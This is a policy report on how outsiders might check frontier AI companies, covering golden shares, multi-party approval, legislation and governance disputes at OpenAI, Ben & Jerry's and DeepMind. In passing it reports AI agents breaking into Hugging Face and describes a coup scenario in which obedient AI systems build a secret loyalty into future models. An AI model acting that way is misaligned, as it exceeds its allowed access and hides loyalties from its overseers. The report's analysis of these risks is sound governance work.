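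The company's tests might put a model just below the threshold for the veto, and the holder of the golden share might then learn that some of those tests stopped early. If the company decides whether the threshold applies, it can avoid the veto by relying on its own score, but if the holder decides, the threshold hardly limits the veto. The charter could name an outside evaluator and keep the model on hold until the evaluator reports. It should also set a deadline so that the holder cannot block a harmless model indefinitely by asking for more tests.

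**Military use.** If the government holds the golden share and wants the armed forces to have a new model before its safety tests are complete, the veto offers no protection, because the government would consent to its own request. The share does not let the government force the company to hand over the model, but the government could refuse to approve the public release until the company did. The charter could require a second holder's consent whenever the first holder, or a contractor working for it, would be the customer.

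A stronger clause would read:

> Neither the company nor any subsidiary shall use a model outside secure testing, release it or transfer its weights without the holder's written consent, unless the named evaluator has found the model to be below threshold X. The company shall give the holder 30 days' notice and all test results. The holder must state the safety grounds for any refusal, and either side may ask a court to review it. If the holder or its contractor would use the model, a second named holder must also consent.

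Advance notice matters more to the holder of a golden share in an AI company than in a steel company. US Steel's charter makes forbidden acts void, and a court can treat a void merger as if it had never happened, but it cannot undo the release of model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. The holder therefore has to learn of a planned release early enough to get a court order against it.

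### Outside control and its costs

A golden share held by a state would place a veto over an AI company with someone whom its executives, directors and shareholders did not choose and cannot dismiss. Neither OpenAI's committee nor Anthropic's trust does this. *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, an article in the *Harvard Law Review*, defends the US Steel share partly because it is flexible. Fixed rules forbid the same acts whatever the circumstances, whereas a company can try to persuade the holder of a veto that a particular act is harmless. This flexibility is an advantage in AI, where a threshold may be out of date within months.

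The same flexibility lets the holder ask for unrelated favours. A president could approve a model after the company agreed to build a data centre in a swing state or change how its chatbot answered political questions, and the public might never learn of the bargain. The US Steel share increases this danger because it gives one person the decision. According to Newsio, David McCall, then president of the United Steelworkers, complained of "a startling degree of personal power over a corporation". An agency that had to publish its reasons would be harder to capture, but a president who could dismiss its head might still get his way.

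Investors may also pay less for a company whose most valuable product needs a politician's approval. An analyst quoted in the Herald-Star's *Nippon Steel finalizes $15B takeover of U.S. Steel* (2025) warned that golden shares could discourage foreign investment in the United States. The Sun's *Golden share in US Steel could scare off foreign investors* reported that US Steel's share price rose 5%, to $54.85, on the first trading day after Lutnick announced the veto. That rise is poor evidence that investors do not mind such vetoes, because US Steel's shareholders were about to sell to Nippon Steel for a fixed $55 a share and would not hold shares under the veto. US Steel no longer has its own share price from which to estimate a discount, but a listed AI company would. Its investors would probably worry less about a narrow clause with deadlines than about an open-ended right of approval.

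The law that produced the US Steel share would be little help in obtaining shares in most AI companies, because it applies to foreign acquisitions. Nippon Steel accepted the share to get its purchase of US Steel approved. According to the *Harvard Law Review* article, a court challenge to the share would probably fail, since judges cannot review the president's finding of a security threat and none of the terms seems to infringe a constitutional right that companies have. An AI company could argue that a veto over publishing a model restricts speech, and the government would find that challenge harder to defeat.

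Without a foreign buyer, the government would need a new law, other pressure or the company's agreement to get a golden share. Agreement would normally require a vote to amend the charter. At Anthropic, the founders' single share carries a majority of the general vote, so the government would probably need the founders' support to get a veto over them.

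## Requiring several independent parties to agree

A golden share depends on one holder, who may be careless, compromised or looking for a favour. Under multi-party sign-off, a model goes ahead only when several separate parties approve. No leading AI company appears to need several outside signatures before a release, so nobody knows how such a rule would perform. Its likely strengths and weaknesses have to be inferred from arithmetic, nuclear command and the weaker powers that outsiders already hold.

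### How many unsafe models get through

Under a unanimity rule, every party must approve. Under a k-of-n rule, approval from any k of the n parties is enough, as when a charity's bank releases money once two of three trustees have signed. Separate vetoes let each party block a model on grounds within its own subject, so a security agency could reject a model because of hacking concerns and a health agency could reject it because of biological ones.

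Suppose three parties examine every model and all three must approve it. Each mistakenly approves an unsafe model 20% of the time and mistakenly blocks a safe one 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three approve an unsafe model 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of the time. But they all approve a safe model just 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time, so requiring unanimity blocks 27.1% of safe models.

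If two approvals are enough, an unsafe model gets through when exactly two parties err (9.6%) or all three do (0.8%), which makes 10.4%. The rule blocks only 2.8% of safe models. In general, if each of n parties passes an unsafe model with probability p, the chance that at least k of them pass it is

P = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to j = n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j parties from n.

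These figures hold only if the parties judge independently. If all three adopt a shared judgement half the time, perhaps because they read the same test report, they will unanimously approve 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0.8% = 10.4% of unsafe models, thirteen times as many as when they always judge independently.

| Rule | Unsafe models passed | Safe models blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One party alone | 20% | 10% |
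| Two of three, independent | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| All three, independent | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| All three, sharing one judgement half the time | 10.4% | 18.6% |
| All ten, sharing one judgement half the time | 10.0% | 37.6% |
| Both of two, independent | 4% | 19% |

Independence therefore matters more than the number of signatures. Ten parties who share a judgement half the time let through more than twice as many unsafe models as two independent parties, and also block twice as many safe ones. In the earlier example of the model whose tests stopped early, three signatories who read only the company's scores would all make the same mistake, while one who reran the tests might avoid it.

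Separate vetoes offer less protection than they seem to. If only the health agency examines biology, a model with a dangerous biological ability gets through 20% of the time, no matter how many other agencies sign off.

Whether to require all three parties to agree or only two depends on how much harm comes from releasing an unsafe model compared with blocking a safe one. If 5 models in 100 are unsafe, requiring unanimity stops about half an unsafe model more on average, but also blocks 23 more safe ones. It is therefore worth requiring only if releasing an unsafe model does at least 48 times as much harm as blocking a safe one. That seems likely for downloadable weights that could help someone make a pathogen, but unlikely for a routine chatbot update.

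### Two keys, one decision

In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, so the usual example of a decision too dangerous for one person is misleading there. PolicyRisk explains that the two-person rule, which requires at least two authorised people to act together, binds only those below the president. *All the King's Weapons*, from the Federation of American Scientists, traces the president's authority to a 1948 policy paper, which left the use of atomic weapons to the chief executive "when he considers such decision to be required". According to the Congressional Research Service, senior officers may advise the president but must then transmit and carry out the order.

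The rule guards against an officer who goes mad or a thief who steals one key, but not against a president who makes a terrible decision, because both officers act on the president's judgement.

An AI company could easily make the same mistake. It might require two engineers to approve any copying of a model's weights, which would be a sensible defence against spies. But if both engineers take orders from the chief executive, the chief executive can still send the weights anywhere. To limit that power, someone the chief executive cannot dismiss must also approve the decision itself.

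The nuclear decision is left to one person for the sake of speed, as a reporter explained on Ideastream Public Media (2017). Some reformers accept this for retaliation but want Congress to approve any first use. *Unchecked and Unbalanced?*, a scholarly paper on launch authority, examines this proposal among others. The distinction applies fairly well to AI. A company can usually wait two weeks to release a model, but it may need to shut down a misbehaving one within minutes. It could require several signatures to release or restart a model and only one to stop it.

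### Dividing control over development

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for dividing power over AI. Anyone who wants to seize a country today needs soldiers, officials and engineers, and enough of them may refuse to stop the attempt. The paper warns that sufficiently advanced AI would remove this restraint. For example, a chief executive could replace staff with obedient AI systems and order them to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models, without any other human knowing. Requiring two approvals would not prevent this if both came from copies of the same model.

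Forethought recommends that AI developers distribute decision-making authority over development, share their models' abilities with several independent groups, log and review how staff use AI internally, and adopt security measures that hold even against senior executives. For military AI, it suggests routing orders through several officials or requiring several high-ranking officials to approve them, possibly with a veto for judges. It also recommends that armed forces buy from more than one AI project. Forethought warns in a footnote that separate suppliers could still have a single point of failure if they all relied on one project's AI. Three regulators who used the same AI assistant to read safety reports would have the same weakness.

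A leader strong enough to stage a coup might abolish these safeguards. The paper accepts that this is a real risk, but argues that other powerful people would lose from the change and could resist it, and that many leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity arose. The second point is more persuasive, because resistance depends on the others noticing in time.

**Joint approval** by company and government is a simpler scheme. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed giving governments legal authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. If the company and the government judged independently, and each missed 20% of unsafe models like the parties above, 4% would get past both. If the government only read the company's report, the figure would be much closer to 20%. The framework is mainly for the US federal government, and Anthropic (2026) says in it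 that it is more confident in some parts than in others.

A multinational project's founding treaty could require several members to approve important decisions. The 1964 agreement behind Intelsat, an international satellite consortium, gave the United States about 61% of the votes but required important decisions to win at least 12.5 percentage points more from other members, so the United States could block such decisions but not approve them alone. An AI project with the same rule would still depend on its host government, which could seize the data centres if they were all on its soil. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar raise a related concern, that a single centralised project would put very powerful AI under the control of a few people. They advise governments to avoid such a project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

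Dividing custody of the weights would enforce the requirement for agreement through technology. The developer encrypts the stored weights and splits the key among several custodians, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. If two of three custodians must agree, the key can be the height at zero of a straight line on a graph, and each custodian gets a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. Because the method protects a model in storage, it works best against an unauthorised transfer or the revival of a shelved model. However, computers must decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls those computers may be able to copy the weights.

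### What outsiders can require now

Government testers, including the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute, already examine some models before release, by agreement with the developers. They can warn a company about a model but cannot stop its release.

Independent evaluators may also face limits on what they can tell the public. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. METR could freely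 publish its main conclusions about risk. But a regulator who relied on the public version would have to trust METR's judgement, and so would add little independent protection.

**State law.** California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model by its release, and send the state reports of serious incidents and regular summaries of the risks from internal use. The law does not require outside testing or anyone's consent. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes, based on its revenue for the third quarter of 2026.

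SB 53 also defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a very capable model trained with fewer may fall outside the law.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours. The legislature's original text would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law does not include that ban.

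The EU AI Act gives outsiders more power, though developers need no approval before release. They must notify the European Commission when a model reaches the Act's threshold for systemic risk, normally 10²⁵ operations, and must test the model and reduce the risks. Under Article 93, the Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine companies that refuse. A voluntary code of practice, which Meta declined to sign, also commits signatories to sending the EU's AI Office a detailed report and, in most cases, getting an outside evaluation before release.

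President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on security assessments. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that the order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release. That same month, the Commerce Department nevertheless told Anthropic that it needed export licences for its Mythos and Fable models, after researchers found ways around their safeguards. Mills calls this the first direct use of American export controls on model weights.

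The Dutch blogger Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, describes Fable 5 as "pulled by the US government". By September he was writing with its successor, Fable 5.1, so the government did not keep that line of models from foreigners for long. Export controls can be a real veto, but they are meant to control what leaves the country and are a poor way to decide whether a model is safe for Americans.

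On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

- internal controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks the controls
- an outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the others

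A company can release a model without the auditor's approval, so the four layers do not amount to four required approvals. The layers may also share errors, because the committee depends on the auditors' reports and every layer depends on records the company keeps. The accord creates no legal duty, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) summed up its terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as an instruction to companies to press ahead and police themselves.

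| Measure | Notice | Testing | Consent before release | Who outside the company can block a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreements with testers | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | Nobody |
| SB 53 | Required | Under the company's own framework | No | Nobody |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | Required | Under the company's own framework | No | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | Required | Required | No | The Commission, by restriction, withdrawal or recall |
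| EU code of practice | Detailed report | Usually includes outsiders | No | Nobody, beyond the Act itself |
| Executive Order 14409 | Voluntary | Voluntary | No | Nobody |
| Export controls | Licence application | Not required | For exports that need a licence | The Commerce Department, for those exports |
| White House Accord | None to government | Outside audit, voluntary | No | Nobody |

A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would go further. It would require audits of four leading developers twice a year and freeze state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Another House bill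 would require developers to report dangerous capabilities (PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026)).

Senate negotiators went furthest. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that their September draft would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. None of these proposals appears to have become law by early December. Until one does, the government's main way to delay a release in the United States is the kind of informal pressure that reportedly held back GPT-5.6.

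### Anthropic's proposals to slow down together

Anthropic argued for much of 2026 that AI companies should slow down, provided they did it together. In June it called for a globally coordinated agreement to slow or temporarily pause frontier development (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control*, 2026). Jack Clark, its head of policy, compared the industry to a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Many employees agreed. By 28 July, 1,134 people, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI, had signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, according to a copy of the list in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Their signatures did not bind their employers.

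Dario Amodei set out a plan in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for urgency: AI's growing role in building its successors, and the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The plan has three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
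3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. The others depend on other companies and governments, and Amodei noted that some forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect its figures on AI-led research, oversight and computing power to change if the industry coordinated. Without coordination, it has promised to show outsiders how fast it is moving, but not to slow down.

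Anthropic plans to use evaluators from several organisations, who would be more independent than evaluators from just one. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Those supervisors belong to agencies that can order a bank to change its conduct, whereas METR can only report what it finds.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI building better AI without people), and pacing the frontier. Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to formalise them. Amodei still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He added that if Anthropic ever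 concluded that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". Anthropic would then be acting alone, and it would be the only judge of when to stop.

OpenAI's proposal for common limits based partly on perplexity also wouldn't require any rival or regulator to sign, because each company would adopt the limits individually. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed work on shared measures but warned that perplexity has drawbacks as a limit. It describes a model before reinforcement learning, so a company could make the model much better at hacking during that stage without changing its score.

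In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) asks whether the industry should regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors when its chief executive proposed slowing down, and that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. A common limit on the pace of development could help the leader keep its lead, which is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set it, though the limit may still be a good idea.

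### Delay, blame, collusion and outsiders

Requiring more parties to agree takes more time. If each of three parties has an 80% chance of finishing its review within two weeks, there is a 51% chance that all three will finish in time and a 90% chance that at least two will. A two-of-three rule also works when one seat is empty, which is useful because panels can go unfilled, as OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI panel apparently did. Governments may be even slower. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the Tolkien character who takes a day to say hello. Parties can save time by starting at the first warning and working in parallel. Fixed deadlines also help if missing one brings in a substitute reviewer rather than counting as consent.

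Each signatory may also assume that the others have checked the model. If this raises their individual error rate from 20% to 40%, requiring three signatories to agree lets through 6.4% of unsafe models instead of 0.8%. At about 58%, three reviewers do no better than one with a 20% error rate. The remedy is to make each party record its judgement and reasons before it sees the others'. Named signatories are also easier to hold responsible than the unnamed "we" who approved GPT-6 Astra.

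Collusion is a greater danger if the signatories are competitors. Two companies could approve each other's models as a favour, or block a third company's model to protect their sales. Rivals often have useful technical knowledge, so they could give evidence but not vote. If approval had to be unanimous, a company could block a safe model by winning over one signatory, whereas it would need two if approval took two of three votes. Unanimity would make it harder to get an unsafe model approved, because the company would have to win over every signatory who objected, while a two-of-three rule would let it ignore one.

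An agreement does not bind developers who never sign it. A careful company that waits a month may lose customers to one that does not wait, and the public may face the same danger from the second company's model. A law that covers every developer selling in a large market solves much of this problem, because few companies can afford to lose their sales in the United States or the European Union. Such a law does not reach a foreign developer that sells elsewhere or a state that builds models for its own use. Waiting can still be worthwhile if the careful company is well ahead, since its rivals have no equally dangerous model to release.

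Agreement with China is the hardest to reach. Amodei wants the United States to seek safety agreements with China while keeping its export controls. He has praised the White House for setting up a hotline between the two countries for reporting AI incidents. Each government can use the hotline to warn the other about a model, but not to stop its release.

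## What happened when such bodies confronted management or owners

Few of the bodies described so far have faced a determined opponent, but three older disputes give some idea of what happens when one does. In 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and took him back within five days. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's, an American ice cream maker, fought their parent company over sales in Israel and eventually lost their seats. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, negotiated for years to become legally independent and failed. None of these disputes was about whether to release a particular model, but they show which kinds of power remain effective when the other side resists.

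### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit had six directors: Sam Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, the chair; Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist; and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. The directors chose their own successors, and the nonprofit had no shareholders who could remove them. Microsoft owned 49% of the subsidiary but had no vote on who ran it. The subsidiary had told investors that it would be wise to view their money "in the spirit of a donation", because its duty to the mission came before profit. This structure allowed four of the six directors to dismiss Altman that month.

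Fried and Reiter (2026), in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk*, reconstruct what happened next:

- On Friday 17 November, the board told Altman on a video call that he was out as chief executive and director. Its public statement said that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. Microsoft heard only minutes beforehand. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned.
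- Over the weekend, Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's own managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that their duty could not be to let the company die. One replied that its destruction "could be consistent with the board's mission".
- On Sunday 19 November, the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that dismissing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI research team.
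- On Monday 20 November, about 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Murati signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had taken part in the dismissal.
- On Wednesday 22 November, the board agreed to take Altman back. Every director except D'Angelo left, and two new ones joined him. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings, and Altman rejoined the board in March 2024.

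The board gave way although no court had ruled against it and no investor had the right to overrule it. The director who could accept the company's destruction may have had a consistent position on Saturday, but by Monday even a director who cared only about safety had good reason to give in. If the board had held out, most of the staff would have carried on the same work at Microsoft, under a board elected by ordinary shareholders, and the nonprofit would have kept control of a company with about 70 employees.

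The staff also had money at stake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, notes that employees held shares they had rarely been able to sell. During the crisis, outside investors were backing out of deals to buy those shares and considered valuing the shares at zero. Three months after Altman's return, Thrive Capital bought employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion a year earlier.

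### What the directors said under oath

The board's statement in 2023 gave no examples of what Altman had concealed. Some emerged in spring 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to DW, Musk wanted about $150 billion in damages for OpenAI's nonprofit, OpenAI's return to nonprofit status, and the removal of Altman and Brockman. His lawyers spent much of their time on Altman's dismissal because it helped them portray him as dishonest.

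Former directors testified that they had removed Altman over his "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight" (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Toner told jurors that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026), and Shivon Zilis, another former director, also complained that OpenAI had released it without telling the board first (California Insider, *Musk companion, former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis testifies in OpenAI trial*). Murati said that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). Altman said he disagreed with such accusations when Musk's lawyer put them to him (The Mendocino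 Voice).

Several of these witnesses had reasons to be hostile. Toner and McCauley had lost their seats, Murati and Sutskever had founded competing companies, and Zilis is Musk's companion. But their evidence matches the reason the board gave in 2023, so they did not invent it for the trial. The ChatGPT example also shows that no voting rule can make up for a board's lack of information. The directors had complete legal control of OpenAI, but they could not have delayed its most important product because they did not know it was about to be released.

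On 18 May the jury ruled against Musk (Gioino, 2026, *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*). Altman and Brockman kept their jobs, and OpenAI kept its new structure. The case was about what OpenAI owed Musk and its original mission, so the verdict does not settle whether the directors were right to dismiss Altman.

### Ben & Jerry's under Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to give the subsidiary an independent board with 11 seats. Nine directors chose their own successors, and Unilever filled the other two seats. The board had "primary responsibility" for Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand integrity. It could stop the chief executive from licensing or using the trademark in ways it reasonably judged inconsistent with the brand. Unilever controlled finance and operations and appointed the chief executive,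 to whom all employees ultimately reported.

For two decades the board and Unilever kept their disagreements private. According to the board, in 2008 the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont, and Unilever dropped the plan after the board objected.

The open conflict began on 19 July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced that sales in the Palestinian territories occupied by Israel were inconsistent with its values and that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract at the end of 2022. The chief executive had added a promise to stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". The board, which had not agreed to this, told NBC that the statement did not reflect its position. The promise would have been hard to keep because, as Fried and Reiter explain, Israeli law does not let a company sell in Israel while refusing to sell in the settlements.

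The subsidiary's directors clearly caused Unilever lawsuits, boycotts and political trouble, but it is uncertain how much of its lost market value they caused. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever's shares quickly lost almost $10 billion in value after the subsidiary's announcement, but acknowledge that the company published disappointing results around the same time. Gioino puts the loss over the following months at $20 billion to $26 billion, and reports that American states sold almost $1 billion of pension fund holdings. Unilever was worth about $150 billion, so the states' sales came to less than 1% of its value and cannot explain most of the fall. Its chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, but he had also failed to buy part of the drug company GSK.

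Unilever reversed the decision before it took effect. In June 2022 it settled a lawsuit by the licensee, Avi Zinger, by giving him permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The board sued Unilever, and they settled that December. Unilever promised $5 million for human rights groups and, in a later amendment, $2 million a year for at least ten years to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise support them. In 2024 the board sued again, accusing Unilever of blocking donations and suppressing its public statements, which Unilever denied.

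In December 2025 Unilever finished spinning off its ice cream brands into The Magnum Ice Cream Company. The new parent limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years in office, including years already served. This disqualified the chair, Anuradha Mittal, and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign the parent's code of conduct, which left only the two corporate appointees. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the new rules.

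van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, takes a kinder view of the arrangement. Writing before the spin-off, she found that the board's formal control had been "surprisingly resilient" and had protected the mission far better than contractual promises. It did last through 25 years of Unilever's ownership. But if the courts uphold the new rules, an owner who could not vote out the directors was still able to remove them by changing who was eligible to serve. A body that elects its own members needs protection against that too.

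### DeepMind's bid for independence

DeepMind's founders sought protection before they had a serious dispute with their owner. When Google bought the London laboratory in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but neither company published its members' names. The board's best-known meeting took place at SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. According to *Book review*, a LessWrong post about Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman attended and heard DeepMind's plans. Both later backed the founding of OpenAI in December 2015, so the meeting may have helped create DeepMind's strongest competitor. In Mallaby's account, Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, felt that the two men had double-crossed him. The board is not known to have blocked anything at Google.

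From late 2015 the founders sought a legal separation. They proposed a nine-member governing board, with three members each from DeepMind and Alphabet, Google's parent company, and three independent members. If each company's members had voted together, either side would have needed two of the independent members for a majority. The founders also prepared to leave. Their plan called for $5 billion of outside capital, and Hoffman had offered to commit $1 billion.

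In mid-2017 DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman told the whole company at a retreat in Scotland that it would separate from Google. Weeks later Google sent the proposal back covered in corrections. The talks ended in 2021 without a new legal status for DeepMind, and the founders never acted on their plan to leave. DeepMind had also appointed a panel of independent reviewers for its health business, but the panel ended after Google took over that business in 2018.

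DeepMind had little to bargain with. According to Analytics India Magazine, it reported no revenue in its first year under Google, which increasingly pushed it to commercialise its work. Google paid the researchers, supplied their computers and owned the company, so the founders could not have taken DeepMind with them if they had resigned.

The laboratory has since moved closer to its parent. In 2023 Google merged it with Google Brain, another of its research groups. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped aside to become Alphabet's chief scientist, as Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports. His successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, is a senior vice-president who reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. In Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers say that losing a separate chief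 executive also means losing some independence. Google described Hassabis's new position as an expanded role.

### The argument that guardians can do too much

The usual complaint about mission guardians is that they are too weak. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also be "worse than useless", and they base this mainly on Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI. Their argument has six steps:

1. A company raises money from investors who want a profit, then lets guardians decide how much of that profit to give up for a mission.
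2. The guardians choose their own successors and answer to nobody else. Fried and Reiter call them "agents without principals".
3. A company can pay executives according to profit, but an aim such as benefiting humanity is too open-ended for anyone to reward guardians for achieving it.
4. Guardians may therefore do too little, because investors, business partners, founders and staff with shares all press them to put profit first.
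5. They may also do too much, because they can impose heavy losses on investors without losing money or their positions.
6. If they misjudge how their opponents will respond, they can damage the mission as well. Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble".

By one account, such confrontations have backfired twice. The directors of Ben & Jerry's wanted to stop selling its ice cream in Israel, but their decision led to permanent sales there. OpenAI's directors fired Sam Altman, apparently because they thought he was moving too fast to be safe. He returned, and most of the directors and some of the most safety-minded researchers left.

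Fried and Reiter think that an override makes double trouble less likely. Guardians who know that a large majority of investors can remove them will try not to provoke that majority. But fear of removal also makes them more likely to do too little. Ben & Jerry's illustrates both effects. With an override, Unilever, as sole shareholder, could have removed the directors in July 2021, before the dispute grew. It could also have closed the Waterbury plant in 2008, whatever the directors thought.

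Their example of guardians who can be overridden is Anthropic's trust, although they wrote before the share sale changed who could override it. They expect investors not to override guardians when humanity really is at risk. This seems optimistic, because investors would first have to agree that the danger was real. In a dispute over a model's abilities, the evidence may be incomplete, and investors with billions of dollars at stake would have a reason to read it favourably.

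### How strong is the evidence?

Fried and Reiter found only three companies that combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission could seriously conflict with profit. They exclude Patagonia and Bosch, which have no such investors, and Hershey and Novo Nordisk, whose controlling charities need the companies' profits to pay for their work. Two of the three had a meltdown. Even if the three were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true failure rate between 9% and 99%. The three have operated under guardians for a combined total of roughly 35 years, which works out to about one meltdown per 17 or 18 years of operation. Fried and Reiter admit that such arrangements might work indefinitely at other companies. Fried discloses that he was an expert witness in a confidential arbitration connected to one of the disputes.

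At OpenAI, how the directors acted may matter more than the structure that let them act. They surprised their largest investor, gave the staff no examples of Altman's conduct and appointed two interim chief executives in three days. Directors elected by investors can make similar mistakes, though they would probably have consulted the investors first. If the 2023 board had explained on the first day how it learned about ChatGPT, fewer employees might have signed the letter. But Murati and Sutskever signed it even though they knew far more about Altman than most of their colleagues did. A better explanation might have given the board some time, but it would not have removed the threat to the company or to the value of employees' shares.

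The directors' testimony also weakens the claim that they achieved the opposite of what they wanted. If they dismissed Altman mainly because he resisted oversight, they failed, but they were not simply trying to slow down AI. Fried and Reiter allow for other motives. They cannot show that the researchers who left would have stayed if the board had done nothing. The crisis may also have encouraged OpenAI to create its safety committee six months later, which would make the long-term effect on safety less one-sided than Fried and Reiter suggest.

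The result at Ben & Jerry's was also slightly more mixed than Fried and Reiter's phrase "the opposite" suggests, because Zinger did not receive the English trademarks and the settlement sent money to Palestinian farmers. But their description is mostly fair, since the directors sued to stop the transfer.

A more serious problem is that guardians' successes are much harder to see than their failures. The Waterbury dispute became public because the board described it in its 2022 lawsuit, and the two delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested became public because its chair had to testify in court. If managers drop a plan because they expect guardians to object, there may be no record. Counting public failures therefore makes guardians look more destructive than they are, though nobody knows by how much.

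### Amoral drift

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that guardians will do too little. It starts from a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales about publicly traded companies. Suppose a company avoids a profitable but polluting process, and a bidder offers shareholders a high price because it plans to use that process. Each shareholder may dislike pollution, but a few shares will not decide the outcome, so each accepts the money. Directors who want to keep their jobs anticipate this and adopt the process themselves. Hart and Zingales call the result amoral drift.

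OpenAI and Anthropic tried to prevent this by limiting shareholders' power over the board. According to the *Harvard Law Review* chapter, they were guarding against the wrong people. Young AI companies pay staff and suppliers partly in shares because they cannot afford to pay them entirely in cash. The chapter calls these staff and suppliers "superstakeholders" because they want profit as much as shareholders do and can also cripple the company by leaving. Microsoft reportedly made much of its investment in OpenAI as credits for its cloud computing service. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut off its servers.

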